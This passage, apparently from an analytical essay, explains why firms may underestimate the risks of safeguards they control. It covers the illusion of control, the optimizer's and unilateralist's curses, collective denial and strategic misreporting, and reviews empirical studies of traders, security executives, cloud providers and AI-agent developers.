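Gino and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people make imperfect estimates of their control. If people know that their observations are unreliable, they should combine them with what they would have guessed beforehand, called a prior. A simple formula for this is:

estimate = *w* × true control + (1 − *w*) × prior

Here *w* is the weight that people give to what they have observed, from 0 if they have learned nothing to 1 if they know their control exactly. Suppose that *w* is 0.6 and the prior is 0.5. On average, people will judge true control of 0.1 to be 0.26 and true control of 0.9 to be 0.74. Both estimates move towards the middle, although nobody in this example prefers to feel in control. Someone whose button works every time has little uncertainty left, so *w* should be close to 1 and the error should almost disappear,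 as it did in the mouse task.

Underestimating a strong safeguard can distort an estimate of risk proportionally more than overestimating a weak one. If engineers think a safeguard that stops 90% of harm stops only 74%, they will estimate that 26% of the original risk remains when only 10% does, an overestimate by a factor of 2.6. If they think a safeguard that stops 10% of harm stops 26%, they will estimate that 74% remains when 90% does, so the true risk is about 22% above their estimate.

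The formula also helps explain why comparisons with other people can mislead. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy observe that the tasks on which people most overestimate their own performance are usually the ones on which they rank themselves too low against others. One reason is that people know even less about others than about themselves. Suppose two companies both have control of 0.1, and the first gives a weight of 0.6 to what it knows about itself but only 0.2 to what it knows about the second. The first company will estimate its own control at 0.26 and its competitor's at 0.42. A comparative survey would classify it as pessimistic, even though its estimate of its own control is more than twice the true value.

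A wrong belief about control can come from sound reasoning. In 2012 Adam Harris, who also criticised the comparative surveys, and Magda Osman gave a Bayesian account of the illusion of control. Bayesian reasoning updates the prior probability of each possibility in proportion to how well it explains the evidence. People can usually influence the things they choose, practise and become familiar with, so it is reasonable to treat choice and familiarity as signs of control. Suppose that half of all situations are controllable, and that these signs appear in 80% of the controllable ones and 20% of the others. Someone who sees the signs should think the situation has an 80% chance of being controllable. If an experimenter adds the signs to a lottery, this person will wrongly conclude that the lottery is probably controllable, even though the rule they used is usually right.

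Gossner and Steiner reach a related conclusion from economic theory. If people inevitably lose some information before deciding, then under certain conditions the way of perceiving their options that leads to the best decisions also produces an illusion of control. But a perception that helps someone choose well may still give a reviewer the wrong risk estimate.

The button experiments do not show that reviewers should lower every high estimate of control. The experimenters could compare each estimate with the true level of control, but a reviewer has only the estimate and must infer the control from it. Suppose that half of a company's safeguards stop 90% of harm and the other half stop 10%, and that a test classifies each one correctly 75% of the time. Engineers who know this should expect a safeguard that passes to stop 70% of harm on average, and one that fails to stop 30%. Their estimates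 will then average 60% for the effective safeguards and 40% for the ineffective ones, so they will underestimate high control and overestimate low control, as Gino and colleagues found. Yet the safeguards they rate at 70% do stop 70% of harm on average, so lowering that estimate would make it less accurate.

The reviewer has a reason to lower the engineers' estimate if their prior is wrong. If only one safeguard in ten is effective in a new kind of system, but the engineers still assume that half are, they will estimate that a safeguard that passes the test stops 70% of harm, when such safeguards stop only 30% on average. A better test reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the test classified safeguards correctly 95% of the time, the engineers would estimate 86% and the right figure would be 64%.

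### From single participants to companies

One difference between companies and the people in these experiments is the size of the stakes. Klusowski and colleagues chose a prize of 20 cents for their first lotteries because earlier research had suggested that the illusion was more likely with stakes of 50 cents than $5. If this trend continued at higher stakes, people making decisions about serious accidents might have a smaller illusion, perhaps because they think harder. But we can infer very little about decisions worth millions of dollars from stakes of 50 cents and $5, and large stakes also give people more reason to misreport their beliefs.

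The participants also worked alone. Averaging several engineers' separate estimates of the same safeguard will cancel some of their individual mistakes, but it won't remove an error that comes from a shared prior. In the formula's first example, ten people who each have a prior of 0.5 and a *w* of 0.6 will still on average judge true control of 0.1 to be 0.26. A colleague with experience of a different kind of system may help more than another with the same experience. These experiments don't establish whether professionals behave like the participants, though researchers have given a similar task to financial traders.

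Feedback is perhaps the most important difference between these experiments and organisations. Someone with a button and a light can learn from dozens of rounds in a few minutes, and still makes errors, while a company may operate an emergency system for years without a real emergency. Experience alone may not make up for this. In *Perceived invulnerability in traffic*, Nae, Truța and Cazan (2025) surveyed 115 drivers and found no sign that driving experience changed the relationship between feeling invulnerable and driving riskily. The sample was small and the drivers reported their own behaviour, so this is only weak evidence that experience fails to help.

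Unlike a participant, however, a company can simulate emergencies, inspect components and try to defeat its own safeguards. Errors in companies could therefore be larger or smaller than in the laboratory, depending on how much the staff learn about the control they have.

The formula makes this dependence more precise. The amount by which people overestimate their control is:

(1 − *w*) × (prior − true control)

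The error is positive when true control is below the prior, and it grows as *w* falls. From these experiments, we would expect companies to be most likely to overestimate their control where it is weak or barely tested, especially if they have had success with other systems and expect the new one to behave similarly. They should be roughly accurate about strong controls they have tested thoroughly, and may underestimate strong controls they have tested only a little.

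To apply this prediction, a reviewer needs to know how much testing supports each claim. Suppose a company says its emergency shutdown works 99% of the time. Twenty successful drills in a row are too few to support that claim, because a shutdown that failed 14% of the time, leaving 14 times the risk the company claims, would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. The company would need about 300 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, and the result would apply only to emergencies that resemble the drills.

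## Why firms may be optimistic even when their staff are not biased

Even if engineers overrate their safeguards no more often than they underrate them, a selection effect can make their firm's risk estimate too low. In some other theories, staff form false beliefs because of how they plan or how they depend on one another. In others, the firm knows the risk but reports a lower one. These theories make different predictions about private beliefs, outsiders' estimates and the effect of rewarding accuracy.

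### Choosing the design that looks safest

Suppose a firm has five designs for a shutdown system, each of which fails 1 time in 1,000. Its engineers estimate each failure rate honestly and independently. Their estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log10 scale, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 3.2 of the true rate. The firm builds the design with the lowest estimate.

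On average, the lowest of five such errors is 1.16 standard deviations below zero. That is 0.58 on the log scale, or a factor of 3.8, so the chosen design typically appears to fail about 1 time in 3,800. The firm's mistake is to keep believing this estimate after using it to choose the design. Each estimate was unbiased when the engineers made it, and the choice itself wasn't a bad one, since the designs are equally good.

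*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. The paper is about choosing the option with the highest estimated value, but the same mathematics applies to choosing the one with the lowest estimated risk. The expected error is 0.56 standard deviations with two options and 1.54 with ten. In the example, the chosen design would look 1.9 times as safe as it really was with two designs to choose from, and 5.9 times as safe with ten. If better tests halved the standard deviation, the factor for five designs would fall from 3.8 to about 2.

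The designs don't have to be equally safe. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof, which in terms of risk starts from this inequality:

true risk of chosen − estimate for chosen ≥ true risk of safest − estimate for safest

The chosen design can't be safer than the safest one, and its estimated risk can't be higher, or the firm would have chosen the safest one instead. The firm therefore underestimates the risk of its choice by at least as much as it underestimates the risk of the safest design, counting overestimates as negative. If the estimates are unbiased, the error for the safest design averages zero, so the amount by which the firm underestimates the risk of its choice must average zero or more.

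The effect shrinks as the designs become more different, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler reported in 2006. They published a correction in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected error is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 they first reported. For designs that fail 1 time in 320, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,200, this means the firm would pick the safest 73% of the time and still typically underestimate the failure rate of its choice by a factor of 1.9.

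How much this matters depends partly on whether the errors are independent. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field, which may all rely on one estimate of how much oil there is. An error in that estimate affects every plan, so choosing between the plans doesn't make it worse. When half the variance of the errors is shared in this way, the factor of 3.8 falls to about 2.6.

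Firms also rarely choose a design on safety alone. If the estimated risk has a correlation of only 0.3 with the overall score used to choose the design, the underestimate falls from a factor of 3.8 to about 1.5. But the underestimate grows when a firm selects more than once. If a system fails only when two independent layers both fail, and the firm chose each layer from five candidates because it looked safest, the combined estimate will be about 14 times too low.

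Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, as in the formula for people's estimates of their own control. If designs of this type vary around 1 in 1,000 as much as the estimates vary around the truth, the weights are equal, and an estimate of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 3,200. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from, which is a fair question about a new kind of system. A reviewer also has to find out whether the firm has already made the adjustment, because making it twice would make the risk estimate too high.

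People don't seem to make this correction unprompted. Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova ran four studies with students and managers for *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*. Tuck, Feiler's business school, describes one of them in the article *Curb Your Enthusiasm*. People looked at listings of recently sold houses, picked the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. They overestimated it compared with their estimates for houses the researchers assigned at random. In a later experiment, people had already overestimated the houses they went on to choose, so a wish to justify the choice can't explain the whole effect. As the theory predicts, the overestimates were larger when there were more options, when the options were more uncertain, and when their true values were closer together. Firms have more time than these participants to correct their estimates, but they would have to know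 they needed to.

### When engineers trust different designs

*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) reached a similar result from a different assumption. The agents in its model reason correctly but start from different priors, and each takes the action they think is most likely to succeed. Agents are therefore more likely to take actions whose chances of success they have overestimated than ones they have underestimated.

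Suppose two safeguards each stop 80% of harm. Half the engineers in the industry believe that safeguard A stops 90% and B only 70%, and the other half believe the reverse. The industry's average opinion of each safeguard is correct. But every engineer installs the one they favour and expects 10% of the harm to remain, when 20% will.

In the optimizer's curse, the engineers could correct the error by allowing for the noise in their estimates. Here they already know that others disagree, but they think the others are wrong. A's supporters would probably accept the theory as an explanation for the optimism of B's supporters, but not for their own.

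The same mechanism produces an illusion of control. A's supporters think that by installing A instead of B they have cut the remaining harm from 30% to 10%, although the choice makes no difference. Van den Steen shows that such agents overestimate both their control over the outcome and their chance of success. A sense of control and a low risk estimate can therefore occur together without either causing the other.

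His agents also attribute success to their own choice of action and failure to outside causes. A's supporters think an accident has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past A, so they see one that does as bad luck, while B's supporters put the chance at 3 in 10 and more or less expected it. Van den Steen (2002), in *Skill or Luck?*, adds that such biases hinder learning, and that two people's estimates of their contributions to a joint result often add up to more than 100%.

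Comparing teams that chose their design with teams whose managers assigned it could test the theory. The teams that chose should be more optimistic, and the difference should grow with the number of designs and how much people disagree about them. Klusowski and colleagues' lotteries fit this prediction, since the choosers' higher estimates came from people who already believed that some boxes were luckier. But a box in a lottery is very different from a safety system, and engineers who have to work with an assigned design may come to believe in it too.

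### The firm that goes ahead

Selection can also operate between firms. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the person who takes it will tend to be the one who most overestimates its value, often because they underestimate the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) illustrate this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* with the case of the landowner Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

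In their model, *N* agents each estimate the value of an initiative, with independent errors that are as likely to be positive as negative. Each agent goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it positive, the probability that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If an initiative's true value is one standard deviation below zero, the probability *p* that any one agent acts is 16%. The probability that at least one acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. The agents in the model care only about the common good and their estimates are unbiased, so the result does not require greed or optimism.

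The same numbers apply to five firms that are each considering releasing a similar product. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the errors have the same spread as in the shutdown example, and each firm releases the product only if it estimates the risk at below about 1 in 3,200. There is a 58% chance that at least one firm releases it, and firms that do will typically have estimated the risk at about 1 in 5,800. Adding more firms makes a mistaken release more likely, but it doesn't change the average error of those that go ahead. A reviewer who sees assessments only from firms that want to release a product will therefore see estimates that are too low, even if the industry as a whole is well calibrated.

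Firms that read the same research and run the same tests will make some of the same mistakes, which weakens this effect. An error that runs through all of one firm's estimates can't affect its choice between designs, but it does affect selection between firms if the other firms don't share it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that rational agents could allow for the problem without communicating. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than their own estimate of the item's value, because winning would mean that everybody else valued it less. A firm could similarly ask what it would believe about the risk if it knew it was the most optimistic firm in the industry. In one version of the model, where true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations,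 and with four, above 1.

They also recommend sharing data and reasoning, but warn that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing. Robert Aumann proved that rational agents can't disagree if they start from the same priors and their conclusions and rationality are common knowledge among them. Bostrom and colleagues consider the assumption of identical priors problematic, and Van den Steen's theory assumes that priors differ.

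The problem reverses when any one person can block a step. If a firm will release a product only when five independent assessors all approve it, the most worried assessor decides. In the shutdown example, the highest of five estimates would typically be about 1 in 260, nearly four times the true rate. A firm with several internal vetoes may act as if the risk were higher than it is, which could offset some of the effect of selection between firms.

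*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical online post, cites Bostrom and colleagues' concession that the historical record does not clearly support their principle of holding back. This is a good objection to a general rule against acting alone, since many unpopular initiatives turned out well. It is weaker evidence that the estimates behind those initiatives were accurate, because the people who went ahead may have underestimated the risk and been lucky, or the benefits may have been larger than anyone expected.

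The idea has entered the debate about insuring AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers the unilateralist's curse together with the damage that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would do to the whole industry's reputation. It also lists overconfidence and the winner's curse among the distortions in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. Trout, who is affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes a mandate that would lead to one specialised insurer covering a few major developers for catastrophic risks.

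An insurer that assessed every developer could compare their estimates and wouldn't have to rely on the most optimistic. Having a single insurer might also help because, when several compete, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk can offer the lowest premium, so a developer will tend to buy from an insurer that has underestimated it. But a single insurer's mistakes would affect every policy.

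### When denial spreads

In the theories so far, people form beliefs without regard to how pleasant those beliefs are. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) drops this assumption. In its model, people feel some satisfaction or dread when they think about the future, which gives them a reason to ignore or forget bad news. Doing so leads them to make worse decisions, and whether denial is still worthwhile for them depends on what their colleagues believe.

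In a simplified example, an employee notices a sign that a project is dangerous. If he takes it seriously, he can protect himself in ways worth 3 units to him, but he will also worry about the losses he can't prevent. The worry makes him worse off by half a unit for every unit he expects to lose. If his colleagues are realistic, they will manage the project carefully and he can expect to lose 2 units. Worrying then makes him 1 unit worse off, which is less than the 3 he gains, so he takes the sign seriously. If his colleagues are in denial, he can expect to lose 10 units. Worrying then makes him 5 units worse off, which is more than the 3 he gains, so he ignores the sign too.

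In Bénabou's theory, denial is contagious when it harms other people, because it makes the facts more frightening for them to face. When one member's denial benefits the others, for example because an overconfident colleague works harder on something they all profit from, the facts become less frightening and the others have less reason to deny them. The theory implies that two firms with the same evidence and similar staff could end up with quite different beliefs.

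Bénabou also derives collective illusions of control and their opposite, collective fatalism. In a hierarchy, subordinates take their beliefs from the leaders. A chief executive's decisions usually affect a junior engineer's future far more than the engineer's decisions affect the executive's, so the executive's denial makes reality much more unpleasant for the engineer than the other way round. Dissent threatens morale, which can be valuable to an organisation, so a firm may have mixed feelings about staff who bring bad news.

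In this model, a temporary reward for accuracy can have a lasting effect. In the illustration, a reward of slightly more than 2 units for facing the facts would make the employee realistic whatever his colleagues believed. If everyone received it, everyone would become realistic and stay that way after the firm withdrew it. Nobody has shown that firms behave this way, and it is hard to measure how much dread an engineer is avoiding. If the theory is right, though, staff whose fortunes depend less on their colleagues, such as contractors or people about to retire, should be more realistic about the same project.

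### Planning from the inside

The way a safety team estimates a risk could lead it to underestimate that risk, even if the team isn't choosing between options or avoiding unpleasant thoughts. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics on past cases. They call this an inside view, in which people base their predictions on their own plans and the scenarios they can imagine.

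A team might list ten ways its system could cause an accident, correctly estimate each at 1 in 100,000, and report a total risk of 1 in 10,000. If records of similar systems showed that four accidents in five had causes that nobody had listed, a better figure would be 1 in 2,000. Rechecking the ten estimates would not reveal the missing causes, and detailed knowledge of the system might make the list seem more complete than it was.

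Kahneman and Lovallo describe a second bias that counteracts the first. People who consider each decision in isolation are too cautious, because they overlook how gains and losses average out over many decisions. A firm could therefore underestimate a risk and still decline to take it. Its decision might be reasonable, but its estimate would mislead a reviewer who relied on it.

The alternative is an outside view, which starts from what happened in similar cases. In the simplest version, described in the course notes *The outside view*, the forecast for a new project is the average outcome of comparable ones. Planners can also adjust a forecast by the usual error. They typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, so a forecast of 100,000 passengers a day would become about 66,000. Planners have used such data for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram.

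Records of past projects can be too favourable. *Investment strategy and selection bias* (Jehiel, 2018) models investors who look up earlier projects that gave the same signal as their own, and invest if those projects made money on average. The record contains only projects that somebody decided to carry out, often because of other information that the new investor lacks, so the investors become too optimistic and invest too much.

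For safety, the signal could be a pass on a standard test. Suppose half of the designs that pass have a 1% risk of an accident and the other half have a 3% risk, and that earlier firms noticed the difference and dropped the riskier half. A new firm that knows only that its design passed will see a 1% accident rate in the record, although the average design that passes has a 2% risk. The outside view is probably still better than ignoring the record, but it works best when the record includes the projects that firms abandoned and why they abandoned them.

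### Reporting less than the firm believes

In a comment on Lovallo and Kahneman's article *Delusions of Success*, published under the same title, Flyvbjerg (2013) praises their account of honest optimism but says they underrate another cause of optimistic forecasts: people deliberately "cook" them to get ventures started. He is writing about business ventures, but a firm that needs a regulator's approval has a similar motive to understate a risk.

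A firm might privately put the yearly risk of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 when the regulator will license only systems below 1 in 10,000. If the licence is worth £100 million and only an accident could expose the false figure, the chance of exposure over ten years would be about 1%, so the expected fine would exceed the value of the licence only if the fine were more than £10 billion. Even an accident wouldn't prove that the firm had lied. Many firms also couldn't pay that much. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover what it might owe, and Trout lists this among the reasons firms take too little care.

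If inspections and whistleblowers gave the regulator a 20% chance of discovering the private figure, a fine of just over £500 million would be enough. A regulator that can't discover it might instead multiply every reported risk by ten. But then a firm that honestly reports 1 in 20,000 would appear to have a risk of 1 in 2,000 and would lose its licence. Honest firms would have to understate their risks too, or find evidence that a dishonest firm couldn't easily produce.

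A firm may mislead its regulator because its own managers have been misled. A project team that wants funding can give managers a low estimate of a system's risk, which they then publish in good faith. An investigator who interviewed only the managers would find no gap between their private and published estimates, and so would need to question the team as well.

### Telling the theories apart

Of these theories, only strategic misstatement directly predicts that a firm's private estimate of risk will be higher than its published one. Banks' internal risk models can be used to test this, because a bank can gain by reporting low risks, and its later losses show whether the reported risks were too low. Strategic misstatement also predicts that rewards for accuracy will change what people report more than what they believe. Experiments on auditors' pay examine a version of this prediction for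 reviewers.

Outside estimates can help to separate selection from the other causes. In the shutdown example, the firm would overestimate the risk of the four rejected designs by a factor of about 1.4 on average, while the chosen design would be 3.8 times as risky as the firm estimated. If independent engineers reassessed all five designs on paper, their risk estimates should be higher than the firm's for the chosen design and slightly lower for the rejected ones. If the inside view were the cause, the firm's estimates would be too low for all five. Several causes may operate in the same firm, which would make the pattern less clear than in the table.

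| Theory | Private and published estimates | Outsiders' estimates | Effect of rewarding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's curse | The same, and too low for the chosen design | Higher for the chosen design if outsiders collect their own data | Helps if staff make better estimates or correct for selection |
| Differing priors (Van den Steen) | The same, and too low for the chosen design | Higher on average, but insiders think the outsiders are wrong | Small, because staff already believe they are accurate |
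| Unilateralist's curse | The same, and too low in firms that go ahead | Higher, especially in firms that held back | Helps if the firm takes the caution of other firms into account |
| Collective denial (Bénabou) | The same, and too low throughout the group | Higher among people whose fortunes don't depend on the group | Small below a threshold, then possibly large and lasting |
| Inside view | The same, and too low for rejected designs as well | Higher if outsiders use records of similar systems, but not if they only check the firm's plan | Small unless it leads staff to consult those records |
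| Strategic misstatement | Private estimate higher than published | Closer to the private estimate if outsiders have independent evidence | Large for published estimates if someone can check them, small for private ones |

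## Studies of managers, teams and developers

Researchers have asked traders, security executives, cloud providers and software developers about risk, but rarely the same question. Some studies measure how likely people think a harm is. Others measure how good people think their defences are, or which risks they would deal with first. A bank manager may think that an attempted break-in is very likely, but also that the bank is well prepared for one and that next year's budget should go on something else. None of these answers shows whether the bank's estimate of the risk is too low unless somebody can also check that estimate.

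### Managers who expect to intervene

Managers may not think of risk as a probability. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) reviewed earlier studies of how managers deal with risk and concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability, and that their decisions depend heavily on which performance targets they are watching. Rhee, Ryu and Kim (2005), in *I Am Fine but You Are Not*, add that the executives saw no way to turn risk into one number and said they had to feel it. A manager who thinks this way may sign a safety document containing a yearly accident probability without that figure affecting the decision. If asked for a probability in a survey, the manager will probably give one, but it may not be a belief that guides what the firm does.

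March and Shapira also found that managers distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. Managers tend to believe that they can use skill to improve the odds, often after they have made the decision, whereas a gambler has to accept them. The 700 managers surveyed in Shapira's *Risk Taking* likewise didn't see risk as a fixed feature of their situation. These findings concern managers' general attitudes, not their estimates for any particular hazard. The attitude is also partly correct, since managers can often repair a project that is going wrong.

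Managers may underestimate a risk by counting on control that nobody has exercised yet. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and its managers put the risk at 2% because they expect monitoring after the launch to prevent 80% of that harm. If the firm then cuts the monitoring budget and prevents only 40%, the risk is 6%, three times their estimate. They may still have been right about how well the monitoring they planned would work. A reviewer should therefore ask which of the safeguards behind an estimate already work and which the firm only intends to build.

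### Traders and a graph they couldn't influence

Traders are a good group for testing whether professional experience removes the illusion of control, because they have a lot of money at stake and often learn quickly whether they were right. In *Trading on illusions* (2003), Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and three colleagues gave 107 traders from London investment banks a computer task in which a line moved up and down like a share price. The traders tried to raise the line with three keys. The researchers told them that the line moved at random but that the keys might have some effect. The keys did nothing, so traders who thought they had raised the line had an illusion of control.

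The traders who claimed the most success in the task tended to earn less and to get lower ratings from their managers for analysis, risk management and contribution to profits. Few other studies connect a laboratory measure of the illusion with job performance.

The result doesn't show that the illusion made the traders trade badly, because someone who is poor at interpreting noisy data might both misread the graph and lose money. The traders also had no control over the line, so the task, like the early experiments on games of chance, could reveal only overestimates of control. Nobody asked them to estimate the probability of a loss, so the study can't show whether their banks understated any risk.

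The banks may already have dismissed some of the traders with the strongest illusions, because a trader's losses soon become obvious. An employer would be much less likely to notice that an engineer overrates a rarely used emergency system.

### Executives who compare their firm with others

Rhee, Ryu and Kim (2012), in *Unrealistic optimism on information security management*, surveyed executives responsible for their firms' information systems. The executives showed optimistic bias about their vulnerability to security threats. The bias was larger when they compared themselves with a more distant target that they shared less information with, and it was related to how controllable they thought the threats were. These results are more relevant to self-assessments than surveys about heart disease are, because the executives were judging risks they managed for an employer. But their judgements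 were comparative, and no record of later breaches shows which executives were wrong.

In the same researchers' 2005 survey, 248 business students with jobs rated the risks to the information systems they used, so it is not evidence about executives. But the survey reports their ratings for different people separately, which may explain why a more distant comparison produces more optimism.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their own risk at 3.9 on average, a friend's at 4.3 and the average person's at 4.8. They therefore looked about two and a half times as optimistic when compared with the average person as with a friend. Both comparisons used the same rating of the students' own risk, so the extra optimism came entirely from rating the average person's risk higher. If executives answer in the same way, the larger bias they show when comparing themselves with distant firms is,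 like the American students' large gap, not a reason to raise their estimates of their own risk.

The students who felt more in control rated their own risk lower, with a standardised coefficient of −0.44. When the researchers' statistical model adjusted for how much control the students thought other people had, those who felt more in control also rated other people's risk higher. Without that adjustment, the link with other people's risk almost disappears, with correlations of 0.02 for friends and 0.12 for the average person. The finding about the students' own risk is therefore more dependable, but, as in the earlier surveys, it could reflect precautions they had really taken.

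The statistical problem of rare events also affects comparative ratings of security risks, at least for the worst breaches, because most firms may truly be less likely than average to suffer one. The problem should be smaller, or even reversed, for attacks that nearly every firm experiences.

### Cloud providers and their customers

Loske, Widjaja and colleagues (2014), in *Perceived IT Security Risks in Cloud Adoption*, looked for optimism by comparing cloud providers, which store data and run software for other companies over the internet, with potential customers. They sent questionnaires to all 247 providers they could identify in one European country and analysed answers from 72. They also questioned decision-makers at 304 potential customer companies. Each decision-maker chose one of the services on offer and rated its risks.

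Both groups rated six kinds of risk, such as unauthorised people reading the data or the service being unavailable. They used seven-point scales, one of which ran from "not risky at all" to "very risky". The providers rated all six risks lower, by an average of 2.81 points, almost half the length of the scale. The largest difference, 3.53 points, was for confidentiality.

These judgements of risk aren't numerical probabilities, and without data on losses they can't show which group was closer to the truth. Unlike the customer, a provider's manager knows the employees who could read the customer's files. That knowledge may be good evidence that the files are safe, or it may make the manager too trusting. Loske and colleagues also suspect that customers worry disproportionately because they have given up physical control of their data.

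The choice of customers probably widened the gap. The researchers wanted companies that had looked closely at cloud services but weren't yet using the service in question, so they excluded 38 that already used it. The companies most satisfied with a service's security have probably bought it already. This selection effect makes the outsiders' estimates of the risk higher than those of customers in general.

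Loske, Widjaja and Buxmann (2013), in *Cloud Computing Providers’ Unrealistic Optimism regarding IT Security Risks*, claim that providers significantly underestimate their services' exposure to security risks. Using several methods over a period of time, they found that overconfidence about the company's control was a major factor in this optimism, and that the optimism made providers less inclined to add security measures. Loske (2015), in *The Inhibiting Role of Unrealistic Optimism in Providers’ IT Security Risk Management*, likewise argues that this optimism hinders providers' risk management.

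If this is right, it is some of the best evidence that organisations underestimate the risks of systems they control, and that a mistaken belief about control is partly responsible. Whether it is right depends on how the researchers determined the true exposure. Loske and colleagues say in their 2014 paper that cloud computing was still too new for its risk to be measured objectively from historical data, so the earlier claim probably doesn't rest on a long record of breaches. The researchers could have used experts' judgements instead, but an expert who disagrees with a provider may be the one who is wrong.

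### Checking how well prepared a firm is

Researchers can check how well prepared a firm is more easily than how likely a failure is, because they can inspect its defences before anything goes wrong. Taylor, Brice and Robinson (2016), in *Perception deception*, interviewed 24 employees of an American financial institution over six months, read its internal documents and looked around its offices after hours. The chief executive rated its information security at eight out of ten, but admitted that this was based more on intuition than data. The other executives were similarly confident, mainly because the institution had never had a breach and they thought it had a strong IT department.

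As a test, someone claiming to work in IT telephoned 60 employees and asked for their passwords. Ten calls went to voicemail, and all 50 people who answered gave their password. The chief financial officer had predicted that some employees might do this but that most would not. If 6% of staff would have refused, the chance of all 50 complying would have been less than 5%. However, the caller was apparently an employee, and a stranger might have had less success.

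The researchers also found that cleaners were emptying employees' special bins for confidential paper into the ordinary rubbish. When the chief executive heard the findings, he said that "on the people side" the rating was "more like a three".

His two ratings aren't directly comparable, since the eight was for security as a whole and the three was only for staff behaviour. Neither is a probability, and an institution that deserves a three may still go many years without a serious loss. But the study does show that the executives overestimated their control. They had written policies on passwords and confidential documents and assumed that staff followed them.

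Some of the information they lacked was already inside the organisation. The IT staff knew that leaving dial-in modems connected was risky, but found it easier than switching them on whenever a supplier needed access. External auditors and government examiners didn't pass on such information either. According to Taylor and colleagues, the auditors and examiners based their reports on a checklist that the institution's own chief information officer had filled in, and never confirmed his answers.

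A single institution can't show how common such mistakes are. In a survey of 9,600 senior executives by the consultancy PwC, which eWeek reported in 2011, 43% said that their organisation had an effective security strategy and was carrying it out proactively. PwC judged from the survey's other answers that only 13% of the respondents deserved to be confident. By that standard, at least 70% of the confident executives were mistaken. But PwC chose the standard and, unlike Taylor and colleagues, didn't inspect the firms' defences. It also sells security advice, so it benefits if executives doubt their security.

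### Do teams correct their members?

Organisations usually assess risks in groups, and colleagues might notice when one person has too much faith in a safeguard. *No Safety in Numbers* (Houghton, Simon, Aquino and Goldberg, 2000) tested whether teams have the same biases as individuals. It concluded that biases such as the illusion of control can persist in teams and lead them to see less risk in a business venture. This is evidence against assuming that a group will correct one member's overconfidence. The study doesn't establish how accurate the teams were, because seeing less risk is a mistake only if the actual risk is higher than the team thinks.

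To find out whether a discussion helps, researchers would need each member's estimate beforehand, the group's estimate afterwards, and the true answer. Suppose four engineers think that a safeguard stops 95% of harm, while a fifth, who has seen it fail in a drill, correctly believes that it stops only 70%. Their average estimate is 90%, which implies that 10% of the harm would remain rather than 30%. The group will do better than this average if the fifth engineer describes the drill and convinces the others, but worse if she defers to the majority, in which case the written assessment will not record her doubt.

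The executives in Taylor and colleagues' study agreed with one another, but they all relied on the same IT department and the same auditors' reports. The people who knew about the modems were in another department, so a discussion among the executives would probably have made them more confident without making them better informed. When a whole team supports an estimate, reviewers have reason to ask how many separate sources of information the team had.

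### Developers deciding what to fix

People who build a system may understand its weaknesses better than executives do. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different teams who were building AI agents. Such agents can use software tools and carry out several steps of a task with limited supervision. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their own product by how important each was to address, and explained the order.

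The developers tended to rank a risk higher if its remedy was poorly understood than if the remedy looked straightforward. One ranked leaks of confidential company data highly because an agent could cause them in many unpredictable ways and the team didn't fully understand how to prevent them. Another was less concerned that an agent would make mistakes when calling its tools, because the team was using an established method for guiding the agent and believed that larger models no longer made such mistakes. Fourteen of the 35 developers considered how robust they thought the agent's underlying technology was.

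This is consistent with perceived control lowering perceived risk but does not establish it, because ranking what to fix differs from estimating how likely each flaw is to cause harm. Suppose one flaw has a 10% chance of causing harm and would take a day to fix, while another has a 2% chance and no known solution. A sensible team might put the second at the top of its list because it needs months of work, while knowing that the first is five times as likely to cause harm.

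Other surveys show a similar gap between what people think is dangerous and what they plan to do. Rhee and colleagues' 2005 paper cites an Ernst & Young survey in which managers named users' lack of security awareness as the main obstacle to good security, but only 28% listed raising awareness and providing training as a top initiative. The other 72% did not necessarily think the problem was minor.

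Giving easy fixes a low priority is dangerous if the firm never makes them. Nine of the IBM developers mentioned time pressure as a reason for putting off work on risks, and 22 mentioned engineering costs. A team in this position might correctly describe a flaw as easy to control but leave it in the product. Like the managers who count on monitoring after a launch, the team would be relying on control it hasn't yet exercised.

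Seventeen of the developers worried that their safeguards behaved inconsistently, often because the safeguards depended on the same kind of AI model as the agent they were meant to control. One said that adding such a safeguard introduced "another point of failure". Ten had difficulty assessing the risks at all, for example because they had no reliable way to decide whether an agent's answer was correct. If a firm's published assessment expresses more confidence than these developers did, the extra confidence may have been added after they gave their views, or it may reflect evidence they didn't have.

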